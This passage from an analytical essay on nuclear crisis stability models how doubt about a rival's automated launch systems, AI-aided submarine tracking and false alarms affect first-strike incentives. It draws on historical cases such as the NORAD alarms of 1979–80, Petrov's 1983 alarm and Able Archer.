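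A puts the probability of automated command at *a*. Its expected loss from striking is

40(1 − a) + 95a = 40 + 55a

and its expected loss from waiting is

20(1 − a) + 50a = 20 + 30a

Waiting is better by 20 + 25*a*, which is positive at every value of *a*. If A is unsure and sets *a* at 0.5, its expected loss is 67.5 if it strikes and 35 if it waits. The advantage of waiting grows as A becomes more suspicious of automation, even though automation also makes B more likely to attack.

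This result does not depend on the particular numbers. A's expected loss from each choice is the average of its losses under the two systems, weighted by how likely A thinks each system is. If waiting is better against both human and automated command, it is better on average whatever those weights are. In that case, doubt about which system B uses cannot by itself justify a strike, and an argument that goes directly from A's doubt to a reason to attack is incomplete.

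Worst-case reasoning does not supply that step either. A's expected loss is at most 50 if it waits, which is the figure if B is automated, and at most 95 if it strikes. A cautious leader who planned for the worse type of rival would therefore wait. A leader who ignored probabilities and compared only the worst outcomes would strike, because A could lose 100 if it waited and B attacked, but at most 95 if it struck. But following that rule would mean striking any nuclear rival at any time, as long as starting a war was even slightly better than being attacked, so the rule is hard to defend as one for cautious people.

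The example may overstate the danger of automation because it assumes that a system which guarantees retaliation also makes an unprovoked attack much more likely. That need not be true. A system like Perimeter, which would launch only after nuclear explosions, would raise A's loss from striking first while adding little to q. A program that launched on sensor warnings alone would raise q much more. A's doubt about the design matters because the two kinds of automation should affect its fears differently, though waiting may still be the right response to both.

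### What can make a strike look attractive

The answer changes if A believes that its first strike would disable B's automated system. Such a system might depend on a few data centres or communication links, and without them B might be unable to retaliate effectively. A's loss from striking would then be 40, the same as under human command.

| B's command system | Chance that B strikes if A waits | A's expected loss from waiting | A's loss from striking |
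|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.20 | 20 | 40 |
| Automated, retaliates whatever happens | 0.50 | 50 | 95 |
| Automated, disabled by a first blow | 0.50 | 50 | 40 |

If A thinks that B has either human command or an automated system that A can disable, A loses 40 by striking whichever is true. Its loss from waiting is still 20 + 30*a*, so striking is better once *a* exceeds 2/3. At *a* = 0.5, A would lose 35 by waiting and should hold back. If new intelligence raised *a* to 0.8, the loss from waiting would be 44, and A would do better to strike.

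In this situation, A waits because it is unsure whether B has the fragile automated system or human command. If it were sure that B had the fragile system, it would strike. The incentive to attack comes from the belief that B is both dangerous and easy to disable. Even if A were certain that B had automated, striking would be the better choice only if A put the chance of disabling the system above about 82 per cent, given a loss of 95 if the attempt failed. A government that knows little about a rival's command system will find it hard to justify that much confidence, although it may be that confident anyway.

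A could also strike by mistake if it combined an automated rival's likelihood of attacking with a human-commanded rival's hesitation to retaliate. Its intelligence analysts might assume the worst and report a 0.50 chance that B's automated system will attack. Its war planners, working separately, might assume that B's human commanders would hesitate and report that a first strike would bring a loss of 40. A leader who received both reports would compare a loss of 50 from waiting with a loss of 40 from striking and conclude that he should strike. But no rival in the original example has both properties, because the automated B that is likely to attack is also certain to retaliate.

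Organisations could easily make this mistake, because one group often estimates the threat while another estimates the likely results of a war plan. Ellsberg warned that analysts who look at only some of the relevant quantities can lower a country's security while trying to raise it. He had military procurement in mind, and it is a matter of judgement whether staffs would make the same error under the pressure of a crisis. Requiring both groups to state which command system they are assuming would be a simple safeguard.

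Finally, feedback can raise q until waiting is no longer the best response. Suppose B knows that A is unsure about B's automation, and B fears that A may panic. B might then raise its alert level, making an attack by B more likely. The feedback formula gives a rough idea of how strong this reaction must be. Under human command, with q starting at 0.20, *k* must exceed 0.5 to push q past the 0.40 threshold. Under automated command with certain retaliation, with q starting at 0.50, *k* must exceed about 0.47 to push q past 0.95.

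This is the clearest way doubt about automation can create danger of its own. B may know how its command system works and have no wish to attack, but it becomes more dangerous to A because it worries about what A's ignorance will lead A to do. The effect might be strong if each side's alert program responds automatically to the other's preparations, and weak if officers on both sides know the other side is nervous and wait for more evidence. Nobody has measured *k* for any pair of nuclear states, with or without automation.

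### Giving way instead of striking

Even a government that expects an attack may have a better choice than starting the war. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. He identified four general conditions that ensure this stability and concluded that the usual reasoning focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages. In such games, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero (Powell, 2009, *Stability and the lack of control*).

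The inequality q > F/S leaves out the option of backing down. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each state can either quit or accept a little more risk in the hope that its opponent will quit. The article is about coercion between states that can both retaliate, so it does not test a theory of pre-emption. But if A can quit, it does not have to choose between attacking and waiting for B to attack.

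Suppose that A would lose 100 if struck and 40 by striking first, and that it has a 0.50 chance of being struck if it holds its position. Holding has an expected loss of 50, so striking first is better than holding. If A instead withdraws its ships, it takes a political loss of 10 but reduces the chance of an attack by B to 0.05, for a total expected loss of 15. Withdrawing is better than striking first as long as it brings the chance of an attack below 0.30.

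Automation could make this way out less effective, because a program that counts vessel movements or radio messages might register A's retreat only as a burst of unusual activity. If the chance of an attack stayed at 0.50, A's total loss from withdrawing would be 60, and striking would again look better. A's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks a person or a program will interpret its retreat. B could reduce the problem by giving its leaders the power to cancel an automatic alert and keeping them in direct contact with A's leaders.

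Doubt about a rival's automation can also make a state back down sooner. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. If state A suspects that state B's software might mishandle the next naval incident, every further step in the crisis looks riskier to A, and A reaches its limit earlier. This is the most straightforward reason to expect uncertainty about automation to make states cautious. The same reasoning applies to limited conventional moves and nuclear threats, since either could set off the system that A does not understand.

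But the same doubt could lead to conventional escalation if A misjudges which side will back down. In Powell's account, crises occur only when the balance of resolve is unclear and each state thinks it may outlast the other. A might expect B's frightened leaders to retreat after one more air raid, not knowing that they have handed part of the response to a program that will continue regardless of their fear. Or A might think that B is bluffing about its automation and press harder to expose the bluff. Powell's model does not include automated command, so these examples extend his reasoning.

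His stability results also have limits. When he extends the analysis to more than two nuclear superpowers, he finds that a crisis among M of them is completely stable if the certainty of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (M − 1)/M. With three powers, a threshold of 0.95 is well above the required two-thirds. A threshold of 0.40 is below it, although that would not prove the crisis unstable. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two other models of escalation and found that the answer could change from no pre-emption to pre-emption depending on the structure of the game and the values of the outcomes. Formal theory shows which assumptions are needed to argue that nuclear crises are generally safe or generally explosive, but it does not establish either conclusion. The assumptions about retaliation and retreat matter particularly here.

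All of these models also assume that leaders interpret the situation more or less correctly. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and deliberate than it is. This tendency would lead A to treat a faulty alert in B's system as a decision by B's president, and so to raise its estimate of q. A could also make the opposite mistake. If it has heard a great deal about B's automation, it might dismiss a deliberate warning as a software fault and continue with an action that B's leaders were trying to stop.

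Time pressure makes both mistakes more likely. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a journal roundtable, links shorter decision times to mental shortcuts and a greater risk of misperception. It adds that AI could reduce this risk by helping leaders pick out the important signals during a crisis. The two-type example shows what a well-informed leader should do with a given belief about B, but it does not establish that the leader will have formed that belief sensibly.

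### Whether AI could find the forces that make waiting safe

The case for waiting depends heavily on how much A would lose by striking first. If B's submarines and mobile missiles would survive and retaliate, that loss is close to S and the threshold for a strike is close to 1. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for Air Force Magazine, Schelling called for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" as soon as warning lights began to flash. A government with secure forces can investigate an alarm, including one that a rival's software might have caused.

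AI could weaken that security by helping an attacker find submarines and missile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, raise the possibility that new technologies could together allow persistent surveillance and tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race. Michael Horowitz describes how this might work in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Drones could watch mobile launchers while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. AI could also suggest where to search and help ships track a submarine once they had found it.

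If such tracking lets A locate B's missiles, A expects to lose less by striking first. If B suspects that A can locate them, B has more reason to expect an attack and comes under pressure to launch its missiles before they are destroyed. B may suspect this even if A's tracking works badly, because A will keep the performance of its algorithms secret. Doubt about automation therefore extends beyond the command system to a rival's ability to interpret sensor data, which can be just as hard to observe as its launch procedures.

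Pimpale (2026) makes the most ambitious prediction in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a forecast published by AI Frontiers. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI might then afford dense constellations of radar satellites to look for the surface wakes of submarines, laser satellites to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow any that were found. The radar satellites could also locate mobile launchers. He also expects cheap space-based interceptors to stop missiles that survived a first strike.

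As Pimpale acknowledges, an attacker would need to succeed at almost all of these tasks at once: finding the submarines, launchers and silos, destroying them before they could fire, preventing or defeating launch on warning, and intercepting what was left. A single missed submarine could destroy many of the attacker's cities. In the two-type example, A's loss from striking a B with assured automated retaliation would have to fall from 95 to below 50 before a strike was worthwhile. Better tracking that reduced it to 80 or 70 would be worrying but would still not justify a strike.

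Specialists in submarine warfare are considerably more sceptical. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the main technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found it highly unlikely that a threat to the submarines would emerge in the coming decades. According to Sanchez, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, offers a real, though gradual, improvement in detection.

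Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years. He argues that algorithms tuned to detect more submarines will also produce more false alarms, and that the side being hunted can jam sensors or deploy decoys. Submarines have also become so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. The sensors and drones that might hunt missile submarines can also protect them near home, where the equipment is easier to install and maintain. This gives the defender an advantage as the technology improves.

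The danger varies by country. American missile submarines patrol largely alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick writes that Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect and stay closer to home, in waters that aircraft, ships and attack submarines can defend. Fighting in those waters could threaten the missile submarines even if an opponent was looking for other vessels. China or Russia might then fear for its retaliatory force during a conventional war, while also trying to work out how an opponent's tracking software was interpreting its movements.

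The studies of submarines also leave open how vulnerable mobile missiles on land are. A launcher on land lacks the ocean's cover, and drones or radar satellites may be able to find it when it moves. Tracking it continuously through forests, tunnels and decoys is harder than finding it once. But states that rely mainly on such launchers, which would include North Korea, have less reason to be reassured by Sanchez and Stefanick than states with quiet submarines. AI-aided tracking is more likely to lower the threshold for attacking a small land-based force than a large force at sea.

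Limited public information can also lead to exaggerated fears. In testimony on China's undersea modernisation, including its "Transparent Oceans" initiative, Horowitz (2026) stresses that his conclusions are tentative because little information is available. A defence ministry may have better intelligence, but it is likely to plan against capabilities that it cannot rule out. Pimpale expects governments to react before any of the large tracking systems is complete if they come to believe that AI will weaken their deterrents. That part of his argument is more persuasive than the forecast of a disarming strike, because it requires only suspicion and some preparation.

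### What governments are more likely to do than strike

A government that is afraid but unwilling to start a nuclear war can make its forces faster or harder to destroy. The roundtable introduction lists several changes that states might make if new technology threatened their nuclear forces, including launch on warning, predelegation and a lower threshold for nuclear use. Horowitz expects faster conventional warfare to create similar incentives, because leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision. These measures are more likely than a deliberate first strike because they do not begin a war, leaders can reverse most of them, and each looks defensive to the government that adopts it.

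Launch on warning is attractive to A if A fears that B's automated system could attack with little notice. The policy might also make B less inclined to attack, since B could not expect to destroy A's missiles before they launched. But it makes A's mistakes more dangerous to B, and B may respond by becoming more ready to strike.

Even a small increase in the chance of an attack could cancel the benefit of launch on warning. Suppose the policy reduced state A's loss from an attack by its rival B from 100 to 90. If the chance of an attack remained at 0.20, A's expected loss would fall from 20 to 18. But if B's alarm at the policy raised that chance above about 0.22, A would be worse off, even without counting the risk of its own mistaken launch. A government can see how many missiles it would save much more easily than it can estimate how its rival's officers or programs will respond.

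If A predelegates authority because it fears decapitation, the effect on B depends on what B thinks A's commanders will do. Schelling pointed out that a person with delegated authority may not make the decision a president or cabinet would have made, because people differ in their values and their reading of the enemy. A therefore becomes less predictable to B while trying to protect itself against B's unpredictability. If B had been relying on a telephone call between leaders to end the crisis, it would now have to worry about commanders who had no part in it.

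Dispersal should be safer in principle. Moving launchers out of their garages or sending submarines to sea makes them harder to destroy, which raises B's loss from striking first. By Ellsberg's standard this is a good measure, as long as it does not greatly improve A's ability to attack. Pimpale notes that China and Russia both have mobile launchers they can disperse during high alert. But B may mistake a dispersal during a crisis for preparation to attack, so A can protect itself with less risk by dispersing some forces routinely in peacetime.

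A might also automate its own warning and response to avoid being slower than B. Ellsberg's analysis of a proposal to station American missiles in Europe shows how such a measure can go wrong. The missiles would have been fixed, unprotected and slow to react, so a well-planned Soviet attack could have destroyed them, and they would have done little to deter one. But they would have increased the damage the United States could do by striking first. This would have given the Soviet Union more reason to fear an American attack and more to gain by acting before it came.

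Faster software could make A more threatening but leave it just as vulnerable if it helped A find targets and plan strikes but ran in command centres that B could easily destroy. Software that helped a protected command post survive and check a warning would be much less troubling, because it would make A better able to wait. B may be unable to tell which kind A has installed. Even if B's leaders began the crisis with little concern about A's command system, they would then have to estimate the chance that a program they had never seen would classify B as about to attack.

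## False alarms and launch on warning

State A's estimate of the chance that B will attack can jump within minutes if A's sensors report incoming missiles. How far it should jump depends on how often the sensors are wrong and on what A already believed about B, including how much of B's launch process A thinks is automated. If A relies on launch on warning, its leaders have very little time to check the report.

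### A warning minute by minute

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater 1980), describes how American officers handled a warning at the time. Officers first held a missile display conference, in which four command posts compared their data. If the threat looked possible, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people and began steps to protect the forces. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the second stage between January 1979 and June 1980, and none had ever reached the third.

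The timeline below combines that procedure with the flight and transmission times given earlier, for land-based missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Minutes after launch | What the warning crews know | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites report heat resembling a missile's | Compare data; order bomber crews to start engines |
| About 10 | Radar confirms the missiles or shows nothing | Launch command aircraft; bring in the president |
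| 10–27 | Radar data accumulate, but nothing has exploded | Order retaliation or wait |
| About 27 | Still no explosion | Give the last order that can save the missiles in silos |
| 30 | Explosions prove the attack | Retaliate with whatever survives |

A president who waits for proof of an attack gets it about three minutes too late to launch the silo-based missiles, and has to rely on submarines and other surviving forces.

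A missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to report such a launch off Oregon. Odom later said the call made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had actually picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

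A government can gain time by accepting weaker evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish between launching when one kind of sensor reports an attack and launching only when both satellites and radar do. They assume that the United States and Russia require both in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. They acknowledge that analysts dispute this and that defence planners may encourage the uncertainty to complicate an enemy's plans.

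### What an alarm should make a leader believe

Suppose A thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that B will attack today. A's satellites would detect 99 per cent of attacks, but they also give a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack. Over 10 million days with these odds, B would attack on 1,000. The satellites would detect 990 of those attacks and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

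If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the general formula is

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / [0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)]

Suppose A learns that B may have automated part of its launch process, and raises *p* to 1 in 1,000. After the same alarm from the same satellites, the probability of an attack is now about 50 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent threshold in the earlier example, at which A would do better to strike a rival with vulnerable forces. Raising *p* would not be reasonable if B had only a system like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions.

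A second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal, provided that its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Evidence | Chance of attack if p was 1 in 10,000 | Chance of attack if p was 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 9% | 50% |
| Independent radar confirms it | 99% | 99.9% |
| Independent radar shows nothing | 0.1% | 1% |
| Radar confirms it, but one in ten false satellite alarms also appears on radar | 50% | 91% |

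The last row shows how quickly a shared fault undoes the gain. If satellites and radar send their data through the same computer, a fault in that computer can make both appear to report an attack. If every false alarm affected both, the second report would leave the probability at about 9 per cent.

If a sensor that should have detected an attack reports nothing, that is also strong evidence against an attack. In June 1978 a computer error caused one American radar to report an attack. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told his superior that this radar came so late in the warning sequence that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning. Other sensors should have detected the missiles first. But A can use this evidence only if it waits for the later sensors, which takes about ten of its 27 minutes.

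The assumed false-alarm rate is low compared with the American record. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months amount to a daily rate of about 0.7 per cent, which would reduce the 9 per cent to little more than 1 per cent. Frequent false alarms therefore make each new alarm less believable, which protects against a mistaken launch but could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

### NORAD's alarms of 1979 and 1980

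On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. A test scenario had entered the live computer system, which automatically sent the warning to other command centres. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre also received data directly from some sensors. Officers there noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, while working radars detected none. According to Brown, officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took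 off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

Accounts differ on whether the alarm affected nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within days of the alarm and had access to the records, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

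Brown assured Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. A different fault caused three more false alarms the following spring. The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to board their bombers and start the engines. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 intercontinental missiles, which had supposedly all landed already.

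NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what their computer was sending. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

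The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But this also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. A software fix meant to catch the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Until then, SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, but afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting them.

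The best-known story from these years concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the repeated twos in the missile counts fit June better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was about to advise the president on an attack that the duty officers had probably already recognised as false.

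Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees with their optimism. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. The senators themselves questioned whether crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of faulty data.

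A launch seems to have been very unlikely in both cases, since the president had not joined a conference and the sensors contradicted the computers. But both alarms happened outside a crisis, in a system that gave several groups of officers separate data. They are weak evidence about a system in which one program combines all the data before anyone sees them.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket

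The best-known Soviet false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Oko, a new satellite network for detecting American missile launches, reported one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missiles. Most of this account comes from interviews and recollections that Petrov and his former commander gave years later.

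Petrov said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed its report. His first reason was a judgment about what the United States might plausibly do, rather than a check on the sensor. A program could apply the same test, but only if its designers had thought to include it.

Admirers credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Sceptics answer that he had no authority to launch anything, and that his superiors would still have had to convene the Soviet leadership, probably with time to wait for radar. Pavel Podvig's account of Soviet procedures partly supports the sceptics, since the leaders' preliminary command would not have launched any missiles by itself. But tensions were high after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month earlier, and nobody knows how the General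 Staff would have responded if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He clearly stopped a false report from gaining credibility, but it is much less certain that he stopped a war.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its trajectory on Russian radar resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia.

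*New Paper*, an announcement by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cites the incident as a time when the two countries came close to inadvertent war. Other analysts doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered launching, because relations with Washington were fairly good, a lone missile would have been a strange way to begin a war, and further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some also suspect that he exaggerated the episode for domestic reasons. The doubters have the better case, but the alarm did reach a president who would have had only minutes to act if the tracking had remained unclear.

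### VRYAN and the Able Archer scare

A computer can also affect how leaders respond to an alarm by changing what they believe beforehand. In the late 1970s the KGB began using a program to assess the danger of an American surprise attack. The program, which became known as VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political measures. The United States always scored 100. Soviet analysts considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

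VRYAN measured relative strength and did not detect or control missiles. Relative strength cannot show that an enemy has decided to attack, but a leadership that believed the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead could treat a falling score as an increase in *p*. The KGB also told officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe themselves. Those reports could then seem to confirm the fear that had prompted the request.

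In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union increased its intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, on a satellite photograph taken on 9 November. The photograph showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base, a week after Soviet units had stopped routine flying.

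American officials drew opposite conclusions from such evidence. A 1984 intelligence estimate held that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* cites records showing that the Soviet military leadership genuinely feared a pre-emptive Western strike.

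Those records make it hard to dismiss the Soviet reaction as propaganda, but Soviet leaders could have feared a strike without deciding to launch one. VRYAN probably reinforced suspicions they already held, though no public evidence shows that its score caused any particular alert. American officials did not know in 1983 that a program was helping Moscow judge their intentions, so they could not have considered how the exercise might affect its inputs.

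### Estimating the chance of a launch by mistake

Researchers have tried to combine alarm rates and decision times into an overall risk. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis. In this type of model, false alarms arrive at random and take varying times to resolve. An alarm becomes dangerous if nobody has resolved it by the time leaders must decide. Barrett and colleagues adapted the approach. If resolution takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes, the share of alarms that outlast the decision time is

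e^(−w/y)

The result depends strongly on *w*. Suppose that warning crews receive 255 alarms a year, the highest American figure for 1977–83, and take one minute on average to resolve each. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm during a 30-day crisis is about 0.7 per cent with eight minutes to decide, and about 32 per cent with four. The one-minute average is invented for this example, and real alarms may not follow this pattern, since a strange fault could take far longer to identify than a familiar one.

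Wallace and his co-authors did not estimate how often crises occur. Barrett and colleagues added that estimate, and also estimated how often leaders would launch. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In calm periods, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, promotion of that alarm to the highest level, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the leaders. The model includes nuclear terrorism as another source of false warnings, but it matters far less than ordinary errors.

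Most of the model's inputs are ranges. The annual chance of a US–Russian crisis is set between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, and a crisis is assumed to last 13 to 30 days. Alarm rates come from American data for 1977–83. After 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the mean risk of a mistaken launch was about 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent. Under the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. The 90 per cent range for the main version ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, so the model gives little indication of whether the danger is remote or alarming.

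The weakest input to Barrett and colleagues' model is the probability that leaders would launch after a false alarm reached them. Since no leader has done so, they began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases without a launch. With no launches in *n* cases, this method gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2), or one in three after a single case and one in 12 after ten. The estimate is high largely because few false alarms have reached a leader, which is little evidence that leaders are inclined to launch.

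The model's comparisons between policies are more useful than its totals. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. But the model assumes that alarms are independent random events and that the two countries' behaviour does not affect the chance of a crisis. It therefore leaves out the possibility that one country's response to a false alarm will cause an alarm in the other.

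### When one side's precaution is the other's alarm

The two countries' warning systems have affected each other at least once. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The projected track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m. and that the president's airborne command post began to roll two minutes later. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. By then, the United States had already taken a visible precaution in response to an ordinary Soviet exercise.

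After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an official could only reply, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm, but only after American newspapers reported it. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert at the time.

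If A does not know whether B's response is automatic, it cannot be sure how long it has to correct a mistake. Suppose that A's false alarms last three minutes on average, and that A starts its bombers' engines as soon as one begins. If B's officers need ten minutes to notice and order precautions, only about 4 per cent of A's false alarms will still be unresolved when B's forces begin to move. If a program in B responds within three minutes, 37 per cent will be. If A thinks officers and a program are equally likely, it should expect about 20 per cent.

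A would then have an unresolved alarm and new evidence that B was preparing for war. B's forces really would be moving, so checking for a sensor fault would not remove this evidence. If it led A to raise *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of attack given the alarm would rise from 9 per cent to 50 per cent. A might not realise that B was reacting to A's own bombers.

A could avoid this by delaying its precautions until it had checked the alarm, as SAC's revised instructions required in most cases. But if the attack is real, the delay may keep A's bombers from escaping. A could start the bombers' engines at little risk if it knew that B's officers would investigate before reacting. If it suspects an automatic response, it has only the first minute or two to weigh the safety of its bombers against the danger of provoking B.

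A precaution may still have effects after it is cancelled. Pacific Command's airborne command post stayed in the air for several hours after the alarm of 3 June 1980 ended. A Soviet officer could have learned the reason by telephone, but a program that counted airborne command posts would still have counted one more than usual.

Able Archer shows how such a sequence can stop. When Perroots learned of the Soviet alert, he advised against raising the readiness of American air forces in Europe. He did not know how frightened Soviet leaders were, and the advisory board later called his decision fortunate but ill-informed. An automatic rule that matched each Soviet alert with an American one would have given Soviet intelligence more apparent evidence of an attack.

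### Whether machine learning would reduce false alarms

Schwartz and Horowitz also mention that better software might save time. Part of that time would come from identifying faults and harmless events sooner, a task for which engineers have data. Around 1980 the Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year, and American satellites compared new heat signals with those of missiles they had already observed. Engineers could train a program on such launches, and on the thousands of harmless events that crews have investigated, to tell a missile from sunlight on clouds.

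But recognising a missile does not establish that an attack has begun, and a program could learn to make that judgement only from simulated attacks. In the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a simulated attack realistic enough to deceive its staff at first, and a program trained on similar scenarios might have been especially confident that it was real. SIPRI also warns that AI systems can misidentify threats, and that an adversary can interfere with machine-learning systems to cause critical errors in threat assessment.

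Reducing false alarms would create another problem, because officers would have reason to trust the remaining alarms more. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. If a program cut A's daily chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, A would have a tenth as many false alarms, but the probability that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. Officers would be right to take alarms more seriously if the program were that accurate. But if its designers had overstated the improvement and the false alarm rate were still 0.1 per cent, officers would give a 50 per cent probability to a warning that deserved only 9.

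Testing cannot easily rule out such an overstatement. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000 a day, a government would need about 30,000 days (82 years) of normal operation without a false alarm. Engineers could run old sensor data through the program much faster, but those data would not include new faults, unfamiliar weapons or the unusual activity of a crisis.

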